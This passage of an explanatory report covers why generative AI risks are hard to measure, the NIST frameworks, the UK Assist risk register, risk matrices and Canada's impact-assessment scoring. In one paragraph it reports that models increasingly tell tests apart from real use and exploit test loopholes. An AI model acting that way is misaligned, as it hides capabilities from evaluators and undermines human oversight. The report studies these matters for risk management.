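# Why the risks of opaque generative AI are hard to quantify, and how to assess and manage them

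## What risk means and why opaque generative AI resists measurement

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code by imitating patterns in a large body of existing material. People use it to draft letters, answer customers, write programs and summarise medical notes, and increasingly to carry out whole tasks with little supervision. These systems sometimes invent facts, expose confidential files or give criminals useful help. Anyone deciding whether to release, buy, regulate or insure such a system wants to know how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do. Engineers have methods that give usable answers for aircraft and nuclear plants. The same methods give much weaker answers for generative AI, partly because nobody fully understands how these systems work and partly because nobody can list in advance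 what people will do with them.

### Scenarios, probability and severity

A risk assessment starts from a list of scenarios in which something could go wrong. Each scenario needs a probability (how likely it is over some period) and a severity (how bad it would be), and the risk of a system is the whole set of scenarios with their probabilities and severities. Similarly, *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some general management standards also count possible gains as risk, while safety standards use the word only for harm.

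Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website for a year and its managers think of three scenarios. The figures are invented.

| Scenario | Probability in the year | Loss if it happens | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot quotes wrong prices and the shop honours them | 0.5 | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| The chatbot reveals customers' details | 0.05 | £200,000 | £10,000 |
| A customer follows unsafe advice and suffers a serious injury | 0.001 | £20,000,000 | £20,000 |

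The last column adds up to £35,000. This is the expected harm, or the average yearly loss if a very large number of identical shops ran the same chatbot. More than half of it comes from the rarest scenario, whose probability the managers are least able to check. If the true chance of an injury is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, the expected harm from that scenario rises to £200,000 and the total to £215,000, about six times the original total.

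An average also hides the spread of outcomes around it. An insurer covering ten thousand such shops could absorb the average loss, but a single shop will probably lose either £10,000 or nothing, with a small chance of ruin. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hiring software. A common rule treats selection as unfair when any group's success rate falls below 80% of the most successful group's. The paper compares two cases in which this ratio averages 85%, above the threshold. The probability of an unfair result is over 60% greater in the case with the wider spread.

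### What a probability can mean

If the shop's staff check 1,000 of the chatbot's answers about prices and find 20 wrong, they can say that the error rate is about 2%, and anyone who repeats the check should get a similar result. This is probability as an observed frequency. No such count exists for the injury, so "1 in 1,000" can only be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a particular person expects the injury given their evidence. Waiting a year would hardly help, because a year without an injury is almost as likely if the true probability is 1 in 100 (99%) as if it is 1 in 1,000 (99.9%).

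It also matters whether more information would reduce the uncertainty. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, however long they study it, because the result varies by chance. If the coin is bent, more tosses will show how far the bend favours heads. The shop faces both kinds of uncertainty. Which customer gets the wrong price is largely chance, but more checking would let the shop estimate the error rate more precisely, at least while the chatbot and the customers' questions stay the same.

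Wilson and colleagues take these distinctions from risk science, which emerged in the 1980s from work on hazards such as nuclear power. They recommend stating a range because a frequency alone cannot show how much is unknown. An assessor might put the chance that a model gives inaccurate information at 25% to 50%, meaning it is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as getting heads in a single toss. The assessor should also state how strong the knowledge behind the range is. A range based on weak evidence is still an honest result, and the decision-maker can use it to judge whether gathering more data would be worth the money.

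Published AI evaluations seldom quantify uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of bias in hiring tools and found that only one of the 21 common fairness metrics could quantify probabilistic uncertainty, and that 75% of the time researchers reported results with no estimate of variability. Most of these studies therefore estimate severity but omit uncertainty, the other half of risk. The review covers a single field, but one that researchers have studied heavily and where outcomes are fairly easy to count.

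### How a generative model works, and what stays out of sight

The best-known generative systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to improve its predictions of the next token. Developers then train the model further, often with human ratings of its answers, to make it more useful and less harmful. When someone types a request (a prompt), the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

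A generative model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one good answer is little evidence that the model is reliable. Fluent wording also doesn't indicate that an answer is true. Suppose that, partway through a sentence about an obscure treaty, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the correct year and 0.2 to a wrong one. About one run in five will print the wrong year, in the same assured style as the right one. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile, calls confidently presented falsehoods "confabulation" and treats them as a natural result of how these models are designed.

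In ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the line of code behind a fault. A language model has no such line, only parameters. This is one source of opacity, which means that nobody can explain or predict a system's behaviour from what they can see of its workings, making or use. The developer can print out every parameter and still usually be unable to say why the model gave one answer and not another. Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, who interviewed 62 data and technology executives, note in *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* that this makes errors hard to diagnose and correct.

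Secrecy is a separate obstacle to measuring risk. Developers know a good deal about what went into a model and how they tested it, but they publish only part of this information. The Generative AI Profile lists poor visibility into training data as one reason risks are harder to estimate. Outside assessors can often only send prompts and read answers. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that such testing misses risks that deeper access would reveal, though they grant that deeper access creates security problems for the developer.

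How a model is used may also be hidden, even from its developer. A company that sells access to a model often does not know what its customers have built with it, and a customer may not know what its own staff type into it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, information about where and how people use models is scarce, and researchers often have to piece it together from surveys, public registers and voluntary reports. A few developers publish anonymised usage statistics.

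These kinds of opacity should be distinguished because different people could address each one. Unreadable internals are a scientific problem, and no law can make them readable. A developer could end secrecy about training and testing by publishing the details, though this would reveal some trade secrets and somewhat weaken security. Learning how people use a system requires collecting data about them, which reduces their privacy.

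### NIST's framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations of any size. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (set up responsibilities and policies), map (establish the context and possible harms), measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, which lists twelve categories of risk that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation, privacy violations and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST acknowledges in the Profile that some of generative AI's risks are unknown, that others are hard to estimate because its uses are so varied, and that the science of AI measurement is immature.

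NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) was still being revised in August 2026, according to a notice above the original text. The notice records that in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These subjects are not about measurement itself, but they overlap with the Profile's categories of disinformation campaigns, harmful bias and environmental impacts. If the revision reaches the Profile, an organisation that took its list of risks from NIST may find the official list shorter. The vocabulary is also changing, as an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the new term currently covers the same systems as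 the old one, and that the legal definition of AI has not changed.

### Seven obstacles to measurement

NIST lists seven difficulties in the 2023 framework. It wrote them for AI in general, and generative AI makes most of them worse.

Third-party components make risk harder to measure. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a hiring manager who asks a model to draft a job description. The employer did not choose the training data and cannot correct it, so the employer inherits any outdated practices and biased wording in it. NIST adds that the developer may measure risk in a way that doesn't suit the buyer. A developer might count offensive sentences per thousand outputs when the employer needs to know how many good candidates decided not to apply.

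**Emergent risks.** Some risks appear only once a system is in place. Many firms connect a model to their own files so it can look up relevant passages before it answers. One executive told van der Meulen and colleagues that such a system can show users data they were technically allowed to see but had never been able to find. For example, a manager who asks about typical salaries might see the directors' pay. The permissions were already too loose, but they did little harm while the files were hard to search. A risk assessor could have foreseen this risk with some effort, but can't list an event that nobody has thought of.

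**Lack of reliable metrics.** There is no agreed way to measure many of these risks, and NIST warns that people can oversimplify or game the measures that exist. Most safety tests of advanced models measure capability, such as whether a model can write working malicious code. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many criminals will ask for such code, how many will get past the safeguards, and what their victims will lose. Ziosi and colleagues make this point about capability tests generally, and add that small changes in a test's wording can shift its results.

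A risk measurement made early in a model's life cycle may not hold later. For example, a model that only drafts job descriptions cannot publish them. If it is later connected to salary records and recruitment websites as an agent (software that takes actions by itself within set limits), a bad draft can reach the public before anyone has read it. Early tests may also understate what a model can do if they give it fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools than later users will.

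**Laboratory versus real settings.** Tests have become a less reliable guide to how models behave in real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to run differently during emissions tests, but a language model can behave differently under test without anyone having intended it. A dangerous capability could then go unnoticed until after release.

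**Inscrutability.** An engineer who understands how a part fails can roughly estimate how often it will. An employer who finds an invented qualification in an AI-generated job description can't do the same, because the model's workings are opaque. The error might appear in one draft in ten or one in ten thousand, and the only way to find out is to generate and read a great many drafts. Even then, the count holds only for the kinds of prompt tested, and a finite set of tests cannot cover them all.

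**Human baseline.** The Generative AI Profile gives the example of a model that summarises patient records and inserts something false, which leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. Doctors who summarise records by hand also make mistakes. To work out how much risk the model adds or removes, the hospital must know how often its own staff make errors, which few organisations have ever counted. Comparing error rates alone would also miss any differences in the kind of error, such as a model inventing an allergy rather than leaving one out, as a tired doctor might.

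According to NIST, being unable to measure a system's risks does not imply that they are high or that they are low. Yet a firm may treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that its system is safe, and a critic may treat a missing safety figure as proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues describe a more careful response. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, though the tests did not show that they would. Adding safeguards against a risk they could not measure was defensible, but it leaves open how much protection is enough. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data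 may leave society exposed.

### Harms without a common unit, and evidence that goes stale

Two more difficulties can be added to NIST's seven. One is combining different kinds of harm. The shop's table could add a serious injury to wrongly quoted prices only by putting a price on the injury. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the harms of advanced AI include economic loss, physical injury, erosion of public trust and violations of rights, and that these may seem impossible to add together. The usual remedy is to weight each harm and take the sum, but then the weights can decide the answer. Suppose one version of a recruitment tool is likely to cause ten unfair rejections and one leak of personal data a year, and another version two unfair rejections and three leaks. The second version is safer only if a leak is less than four times as bad as an unfair rejection, and testing cannot settle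 whether it is.

A practical way round this is for organisations to describe every risk by its consequences for themselves. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin about draft guidance on technology risk, recommends describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with the organisation's other risks. This is sensible for setting a budget, but when the harm falls on somebody else, it measures the organisation's loss instead of theirs. An applicant whom the tool unfairly rejects loses a job, while the employer records at most a complaint or some bad publicity, and nothing if the applicant never finds out.

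The other difficulty is that measurements go out of date, because a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight without changing the product's name. If the shop measured an error rate of 2% in March and the supplier updated the model in April, that figure applies to a system that customers no longer use. The new model's error rate may be similar, but the shop needs a reason to think so. Van der Meulen and colleagues quote an executive whose supplier forbids its staff to show customers any slide deck more than 48 hours old, because the contents will be out of date. Evidence about weapons has aged too. In July 2024 NIST could cite research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. Within about a year, companies were testing new models for which they could not rule out meaningful help. Aircraft also change,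 but slowly enough that experience with one version is useful for assessing the next.

### Three tools for managing what cannot be measured well

An organisation still has to set its risk tolerance, the level of risk it is ready to accept. NIST deliberately leaves that level to organisations and any rules that bind them. The organisation also has to judge the residual risk, which remains after countermeasures are in place. NIST points out that this risk falls directly on users and the people around them. Organisations mostly rely on three tools to make these decisions.

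A risk register is a maintained list of risks, each with a rating, an owner, countermeasures and a review date. It is mainly used to make somebody responsible for each risk and to let managers compare risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), which is draft guidance, proposes that organisations feed their technology risk registers into a single enterprise-wide risk profile.

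An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. It is made before the system is used or changed. It starts with the people affected, many of whom will never use the system, whereas a risk register follows the organisation's list of risks.

Continuous monitoring means regularly collecting and reviewing evidence about a system's behaviour and effects while it is in use. It is the only one of the three that can catch a failure nobody predicted, but only if someone is collecting the right records. That condition is far from met. After a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

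## A risk register for the UK government's Assist writing tool

In November 2023 the UK government began piloting a writing assistant called Assist. It serves about 6,500 civil servants who write press releases, plan campaigns and run other public communications. Many of them had reported spending much of their time on first drafts, according to Government Communications' *Introducing Assist*. A team in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, built the first prototype in six weeks, according to Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI*. The same team kept a risk register for the tool and published its method in June 2025.

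Assist is mostly a layer of software around another company's model. A user types a request or picks one of more than 50 ready-made prompts. The software sends this to a large language model, along with relevant passages from official guidance if the user wants them. According to the Cabinet Office's public record of the tool, the team compared two OpenAI models with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 early in development, and by October 2025 Assist ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The team had no part in training Claude. They could change the instructions, documents, staff training and rules of use, but not the model itself.

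### Why the team looked for hidden risks

*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (Cabinet Office, 2025) defines hidden risks as unintended consequences that are easy to overlook, or that stay invisible until they become an obvious problem or a crisis. They come from how well-meaning people use a tool, not from anything concealed inside the model. The toolkit compares them with the causes of aviation accidents, 60% to 80% of which come from problems such as poor maintenance and miscommunication, not from storms or engine failures. Nobody has a comparable count for generative AI, so it is only a reasonable guess that its accidents will follow the same pattern.

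The team had few past incidents to learn from, so it wrote imaginary ones. In one, a manager cuts staff, assuming that an AI assistant will do their work, and the people who remain are afraid to object. In another, a researcher asks for findings that demonstrate a policy's benefits, and the model's summary plays down the evidence against it. In a third, an employee hands every routine task to AI, has only difficult work left, and becomes exhausted. Better filters on the model's output would not prevent the exhaustion or the staff cuts. The employer might also never trace the exhaustion to the tool, since staff can be tired for many other reasons.

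Organisations often rely on a person to check the output (a "human in the loop"), or on terms of use that make the user responsible. The Cabinet Office considers both inadequate by themselves, because checkers may lack the time, expertise or authority to object, and few people read terms and conditions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled its bail recommendations, while the other 10% did better. The Cabinet Office cites this study but incorrectly reports that 90% of the overrides introduced more bias. The actual finding still supports its warning, but also suggests that an organisation could gain a lot by choosing its checkers well. Assist uses both safeguards. Its terms make users responsible for what they do with the output, and before getting access they must complete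 a course that covers how to check it.

The team calls its approach a pre-mortem, a procedure the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A leader asks a group to suppose that its project has already failed badly. Each member separately writes down reasons for the failure, and the group then collects these and looks for ways to prevent them. People find it easier to voice doubts when everyone is already assuming the project failed, and writing separately stops the most senior person from setting the agenda.

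The Assist team worked more loosely, from a list of questions, such as whether time pressure is likely to stop people checking outputs and whether leaders might shrink a team because of what they assume the tool can do. Such questions help a group think about matters outside its expertise, but they can't reveal a failure that nobody in the group can imagine.

### From over 100 risks to 33

The method has five steps: set up a working group, identify possible risks, rank them, monitor and reduce them, and keep reviewing the list. For Assist, the working group included engineers, data scientists, behavioural scientists, evaluation specialists, and human resources and training staff. An engineer may know which questions the model tends to get wrong, but a trainer is more likely to know which advice staff ignore.

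To find risks, the team surveyed and interviewed users and read random samples of early prompts without the users' names. Many people were using Assist to summarise documents and draft communications plans, so the team asked whether the tool was good at these tasks and what could go wrong if more people used it in the same way. This based the list on real use, but the early users were not typical. The Cabinet Office's companion guide, *The People Factor* (2025), reports that a large proportion of those signing up had already used AI tools and were confident with them. Novices may make different mistakes, which a sample of early prompts would mostly miss.

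The team recorded every risk it could think of, however unlikely, for a total of more than 100. (The companion guide says "over 90".) It then ranked them in workshops by expected likelihood and severity and kept 33 as priorities, grouped into six categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | A question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | People use inaccurate or mediocre output | Will deadlines stop people checking? |
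| Task-tool mismatch | People use the tool for jobs it does badly | Do users know what it is for? |
| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | Staff or the public react badly to the roll-out | Will staff see a threat to their jobs? |
| Workflow and organisational challenges | The tool disrupts work, or only some staff adopt it | Will staff lose their easy tasks and be left with exhausting ones? |
| Ethics | Use of the tool breaches rights or ethical standards | Could biased decisions become faster or more frequent? |
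| Human connection and technological overreliance | Software replaces people where people are needed | Does the task need something only a human can provide? |

The Cabinet Office's public record adds a seventh category for technical risks, which covers cyber security and accessibility.

The team admits that likelihood and severity were hard to judge. It kept revising its ratings, adding new risks and demoting those that it felt had not materialised or that it had dealt with. Demoting a risk is itself risky, because the problem may have occurred without anyone noticing.

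Each category had an owner on the project team. An AI engineer and a behavioural scientist shared quality assurance, because an unchecked error is partly a technical fault and partly a human one. The team mapped the risks onto the stages a user goes through, from first hearing about Assist to using it regularly, to see where safeguards would help. It tracked some risks with data it already had, such as login rates, and added survey questions for others. Countermeasures included sessions for senior leaders, short webinars and the ready-made prompts. The compulsory course described the model as "like an enhanced form of predictive text", so that users might work out that it could be poor at maths.

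The team reviews the risks for 45 minutes every fortnight. Going through all 33 priorities would leave about 80 seconds for each, so members instead report anything they have noticed, and the group decides whether to collect more information or add a countermeasure. This keeps the work manageable for a small team, which would soon abandon a process that took too long. But it also means that a risk may get no attention if its owner has no evidence to look at.

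### One register entry in full

*A human-centred approach to scaling and de-risking AI tools* (Cabinet Office, 2025) includes a blank risk register. The entry below is an invented example of how one department might complete it. It is based on one of the toolkit's scenarios, in which an analyst with an urgent deadline copies AI-generated research into a briefing after a quick look, and colleagues cite it before anyone discovers that it is wrong.

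| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | An official has a few hours to write about an unfamiliar policy, and Assist's answer sounds authoritative |
| Event | The official copies a false statement into a briefing without checking it against an official source |
| Effect | Colleagues repeat the statement, and the department makes a decision that it later has to reverse |
| Likelihood | Possible: 25% to 50% in the next year, best guess 40% |
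| Severity | Level 3 of 5: a loss of £10,000 to £100,000, best guess £50,000 |
| Owner | Head of the briefing team, advised by Assist's quality assurance leads |
| Indicator | Share of sampled Assist drafts with a serious false statement, and share of deliberately planted errors that officials catch |
| Countermeasure | A second official checks every factual statement against its source, and deadlines allow time for this |
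| Residual risk | Unlikely: 5% to 25% in the next year, best guess 10%; severity unchanged |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model behind Assist changes |

Separating cause, event and effect shows where a countermeasure could act. A longer deadline can address the cause, a second reader can prevent the event, and issuing corrections quickly can limit the effect. An entry that read only "inaccurate outputs" would give the risk's owner much less help in choosing a countermeasure.

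The head of the briefing team owns this risk because that person can move a deadline. Assist's category owners could improve the prompts and the training, but they did not run the more than 200 organisations where people use the tool. Someone writing a register can easily assign a risk to a person who understands it but has no power over its cause.

The 40% is a guess, but the department could calculate it from smaller guesses that are easier to check. Suppose officials use Assist for 1,000 briefings a year, 2% of the drafts contain a serious false statement, officials miss 10% of these, and a quarter of the missed ones affect a decision. That comes to an average of 0.5 bad decisions a year, which means about a 39% chance of at least one. If officials miss 30% of the false statements instead of 10%, the chance rises to 78%. The residual figure of 10% assumes that the second reader catches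 four-fifths of the false statements the first official missed.

This breakdown also helps with choosing an indicator. The department would learn very little from counting serious errors in a random sample of 100 finished briefings. On these assumptions, only 2 briefings in 1,000 would contain one, so the sample would have an 82% chance of containing none. Sampling unchecked drafts would be more informative, because errors in them are ten times as common. Planting errors, with safeguards to remove them before anyone relies on the text, would show how many the officials catch.

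Severity is harder to estimate for a general-purpose tool because it depends on the document. Government Communications' *STOP project* describes how more than 100 officials in 17 departments used Assist to write crisis communications plans, and people reviewed all of its outputs. A wrong telephone number in such a plan could lead to deaths, whereas in a staff newsletter it might waste a few minutes. Crisis plans therefore need their own entry in the register.

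### How a risk matrix can reverse the order of risks

The Cabinet Office lets each organisation choose how to rank its risks. A common choice is a risk matrix, a grid that gives a rating for each combination of likelihood and severity. The matrix in *Risk assessment for use of AI*, the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance for Australian government bodies, has five severity levels, from 1 (the mildest consequence) to 5 (the worst). It gives the following ratings for three of its likelihood levels.

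| Severity | If rare | If unlikely | If possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Low | Low | Low |
| Level 2 | Low | Low | Medium |
| Level 3 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Level 4 | Medium | Medium | High |
| Level 5 | Medium | High | High |

Suppose a department defines "possible" as a 25% to 50% chance a year and "unlikely" as 5% to 25%, as in the register entry, and level 4 as a loss of £100,000 to £1 million. Official registers use bands this wide. The UK's 2023 National Risk Register placed a serious cyberattack in the 5% to 25% band, according to a comment published by Professional Security. The department now compares two invented risks.

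| Risk | Probability in the year | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaflet drafted with Assist gives a wrong date and needs reprinting | 30% | £120,000 | High | £36,000 |
| A campaign drafted with Assist misstates who can claim a benefit | 20% | £900,000 | Medium | £180,000 |

The matrix ranks the leaflet above the benefits campaign, although the campaign's expected harm is five times as great. The leaflet's loss is only just inside level 4 and the campaign's is near the top of it, but the matrix scores them the same, so the leaflet's modestly higher probability puts it first. A department using the matrix that could deal with only one of them would choose the wrong one.

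In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices can do even worse when likelier risks are less severe. Cox gives the example of a two-by-two matrix in which likelihood and severity run from 0 to 1 and are each divided at 0.5. A risk is high if both numbers are above 0.5, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise. Suppose the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, with an expected harm (likelihood times severity) of 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is rated medium, with an expected harm of 0.09. Every low risk in this set is worse than every medium one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

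Generative AI may often produce this pattern of small daily errors and rare serious ones. A matrix can also hide an improvement. In the register entry above, the second reader cuts the probability from 40% to 10% and the expected harm from £20,000 to £5,000, but the rating on the Australian matrix stays at medium. A manager who looked only at the rating would see no reason to pay for the second reader.

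Defenders of the matrix say it is meant for sorting risks and starting a discussion, not for calculation. If an engineer rates a risk unlikely and a trainer rates it likely, they have to explain why, and their reasons may be more useful than the rating. The Assist team had over 100 hypothetical risks and very little data, so exact probabilities would have been guesses too. Some governments use scored questionnaires, and some researchers have asked large panels of experts to rank risks, but a small team can hold a workshop in an afternoon.

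This is a good argument for using a matrix to begin a discussion, but a weaker one for using a ranking to decide which risks to stop watching. Whether or not the Assist team drew a grid, it sorted by the same two rough judgements and set aside about two-thirds of its list. Someone is monitoring the 33 priorities, so a mistake about one of them has a fair chance of being noticed, but a risk that the team wrongly set aside may have no owner or indicator to reveal the mistake. A team could reduce this danger with little effort by writing its best guesses and ranges next to each rating, as in the entry above, and occasionally re-examining a few of the discarded risks. CDDO's *Purpose of the Toolkit*, which introduces a separate UK government toolkit for AI risk, goes further by including an overall profile with the chances of different degrees of success and failure.

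### The evidence that Assist became safer

The Cabinet Office's published figures on Assist are encouraging. *Accelerating content creation for government communicators* reports that by May 2025 the tool had over 4,500 users, that 98% of those surveyed found it useful, and that 88% of users said they used its outputs in their work. *The People Factor* adds that the completion rate for AI training rose by 180%, that users' confidence in using AI at work improved by 23%, and that the team had "de-risked" more than 50 uses of the tool.

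Here, "de-risked" means that the team had put countermeasures in place. The Cabinet Office gives no before-and-after error rates, so we can't tell how much any risk fell. The rise in users' confidence may mean that they had learned to spot errors, or that they had become more inclined to trust the output without checking it.

The team measured time savings more carefully. Surveys of users suggested that Assist saved them about three hours a week. The Civil Service's *Government Communications scoop National AI Award* (2025) gives the saving as 3.5 weeks a year, which is about the same. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that people often overestimate such savings, so its evaluation plan also includes exercises that time tasks with and without Assist.

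The same exercises could measure errors. Both groups would write briefings from the same documents, and assessors who did not know which group had written which would check every factual statement. Comparing users with and without a particular countermeasure in the same way would show whether it worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% of briefings with a serious error to 2%, by the usual statistical standard, the team would need roughly 1,100 briefings in each group. That is a lot for one small team, but perhaps not for a profession of 6,500 people whose work is writing.

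An outside panel assessed Assist in April 2025 against the government's standard for digital services. The tool passed on all 14 points, according to *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)* (2025). The points include users' needs, privacy and reliable operation, but none deals specifically with the accuracy of AI-written text. The panel did suggest that the team consider a permanent or long-term content designer, who could assess the quality of what Assist produces.

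Later publications do not fill the gap. The OECD's *Government Communication Service Assist* (2026), a July 2026 entry in an international database of AI policies, reports that over 90% of the 6,500 communicators now use the tool. Its figures for time saved, usefulness and confidence are the same as those from May 2025, and it gives none for errors or harm. Government Communications' list of its publications on Assist includes the two guides, the outside assessment, a technical record and the source code, but no study of errors.

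The growth in use makes this more important. The number of users rose by about 30%, from about 4,500 to more than 5,850. If they made mistakes at the same rate, the number of mistakes would have risen by a similar proportion. The newer model may make fewer errors, and the training may have taught people to catch more of them. The register gave each category of risk an owner and a regular place on an agenda, but the published figures don't show whether officials were catching nearly every false statement or hardly any.

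## Impact assessments in Canada's scored questionnaire and the Grok case

The Assist team could choose its own questions and ratings, but a Canadian federal department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it wants software to help decide who gets a benefit, a permit or a government job. This online questionnaire converts the department's answers into a score, which puts the system at one of four impact levels, each with its own duties. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, maintains the form. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the directive requiring the assessment dates from March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020.

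### Which generative tools need an assessment

The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system needs an assessment if it makes or contributes to such a decision at any point, even when an officer has the final say. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of covered systems that could easily use a language model, including software that summarises an applicant's file for an officer deciding eligibility and a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers.

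The directive doesn't cover many everyday uses of generative AI. The guide's examples include summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues, brainstorming, drafting documents, and a chatbot that directs people to government websites. Most uses of a Canadian copy of Assist would therefore not need the assessment, although a press release that misstates who can claim a benefit might mislead thousands of people. Privacy and security rules would still apply, and the guide suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily for systems it doesn't cover, such as those that support policy decisions.

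The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It exempts research and experiments, but not pilots whose outputs affect real clients.

Updates are harder to classify. A department needs a new assessment if it upgrades a system's analytical capabilities, but not if it retrains the model without significantly changing what the system can do. When a supplier replaces the language model behind a product, the department may not know which kind of change this is until it tests the new version.

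### From answers to an impact level

The current form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about countermeasures, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide to the form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists the maximum score for each area.

| Risk area | Subjects include | Questions | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged groups, risk of exploitation | 10 | 22 |
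| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Difficulty of explanation, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Rights, health, income, how long effects last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security, bias | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | | **65** | **169** |

The points from these areas add up to the raw impact score. Countermeasures are scored separately out of 77, with 10 points for consultation and 67 for measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 points, which in practice means 62, it deducts 15% from its raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing.

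The department then divides the result by 169. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high). The department must complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and it must publish the final version.

The table below lists the main duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, so some details may have changed. Peer review and human involvement still increase with the impact level.

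| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts to consult | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
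| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board |

A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. Departments have some duties at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

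### How one answer can change the level

Suppose a department wants a language model to read applications for a housing benefit and recommend approval or refusal. The scores in this example are invented, but the maximum scores come from the form.

| Area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 8 |
| Impact | 29 | 52 |
| Data | 27 | 55 |
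| **Raw impact score** | **87** | **169** |

If the department earns 61 points for countermeasures, it gets no deduction, and the system's score is 87 out of 169, or 51.5%, which is Level III. With 62 points, the department gets the deduction, which lowers the score to 73.95, or 43.8%, and puts the system at Level II.

Under the 2023 duties, that single point removes the need for a human to make the final decision and for the department's top official to approve the system. On an earlier version of the form, a department earned one point by saying it would have a way to collect feedback from users. If that answer still earns a point, it could be enough to let the software refuse housing benefit by itself.

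An answer about risk can also change a system's level. In the earlier version, a system scored four points if it made assessments requiring judgement or discretion. On today's scale, four more points would move a system with 84 points and no deduction from 49.7% (Level II) to 52.1% (Level III). Two careful officials could easily disagree about whether summarising an application requires judgement.

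The risk matrix has the same problem, because any system of levels needs boundaries. The Canadian deduction makes it worse because it is all or nothing, so neither a department with no countermeasures nor one with 61 points' worth gets a deduction. The deduction also does not depend on which harm the countermeasures address, so good record-keeping and privacy protection can reduce the points a system received for its possible effects on health.

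### The assessment of a federal pay assistant

Public Services and Procurement Canada handles pay for federal employees, many of whom have had pay problems since the government introduced its Phoenix pay system. The department built an AI assistant to help its staff clear a backlog of cases, starting with those more than 365 days old that involved employees temporarily doing a higher-paid job. The assistant compares Phoenix data with pay rules and collective agreements, then writes a summary with recommendations. A compensation agent decides what to do. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* reports that agents spent an average of 22% less time on these cases.

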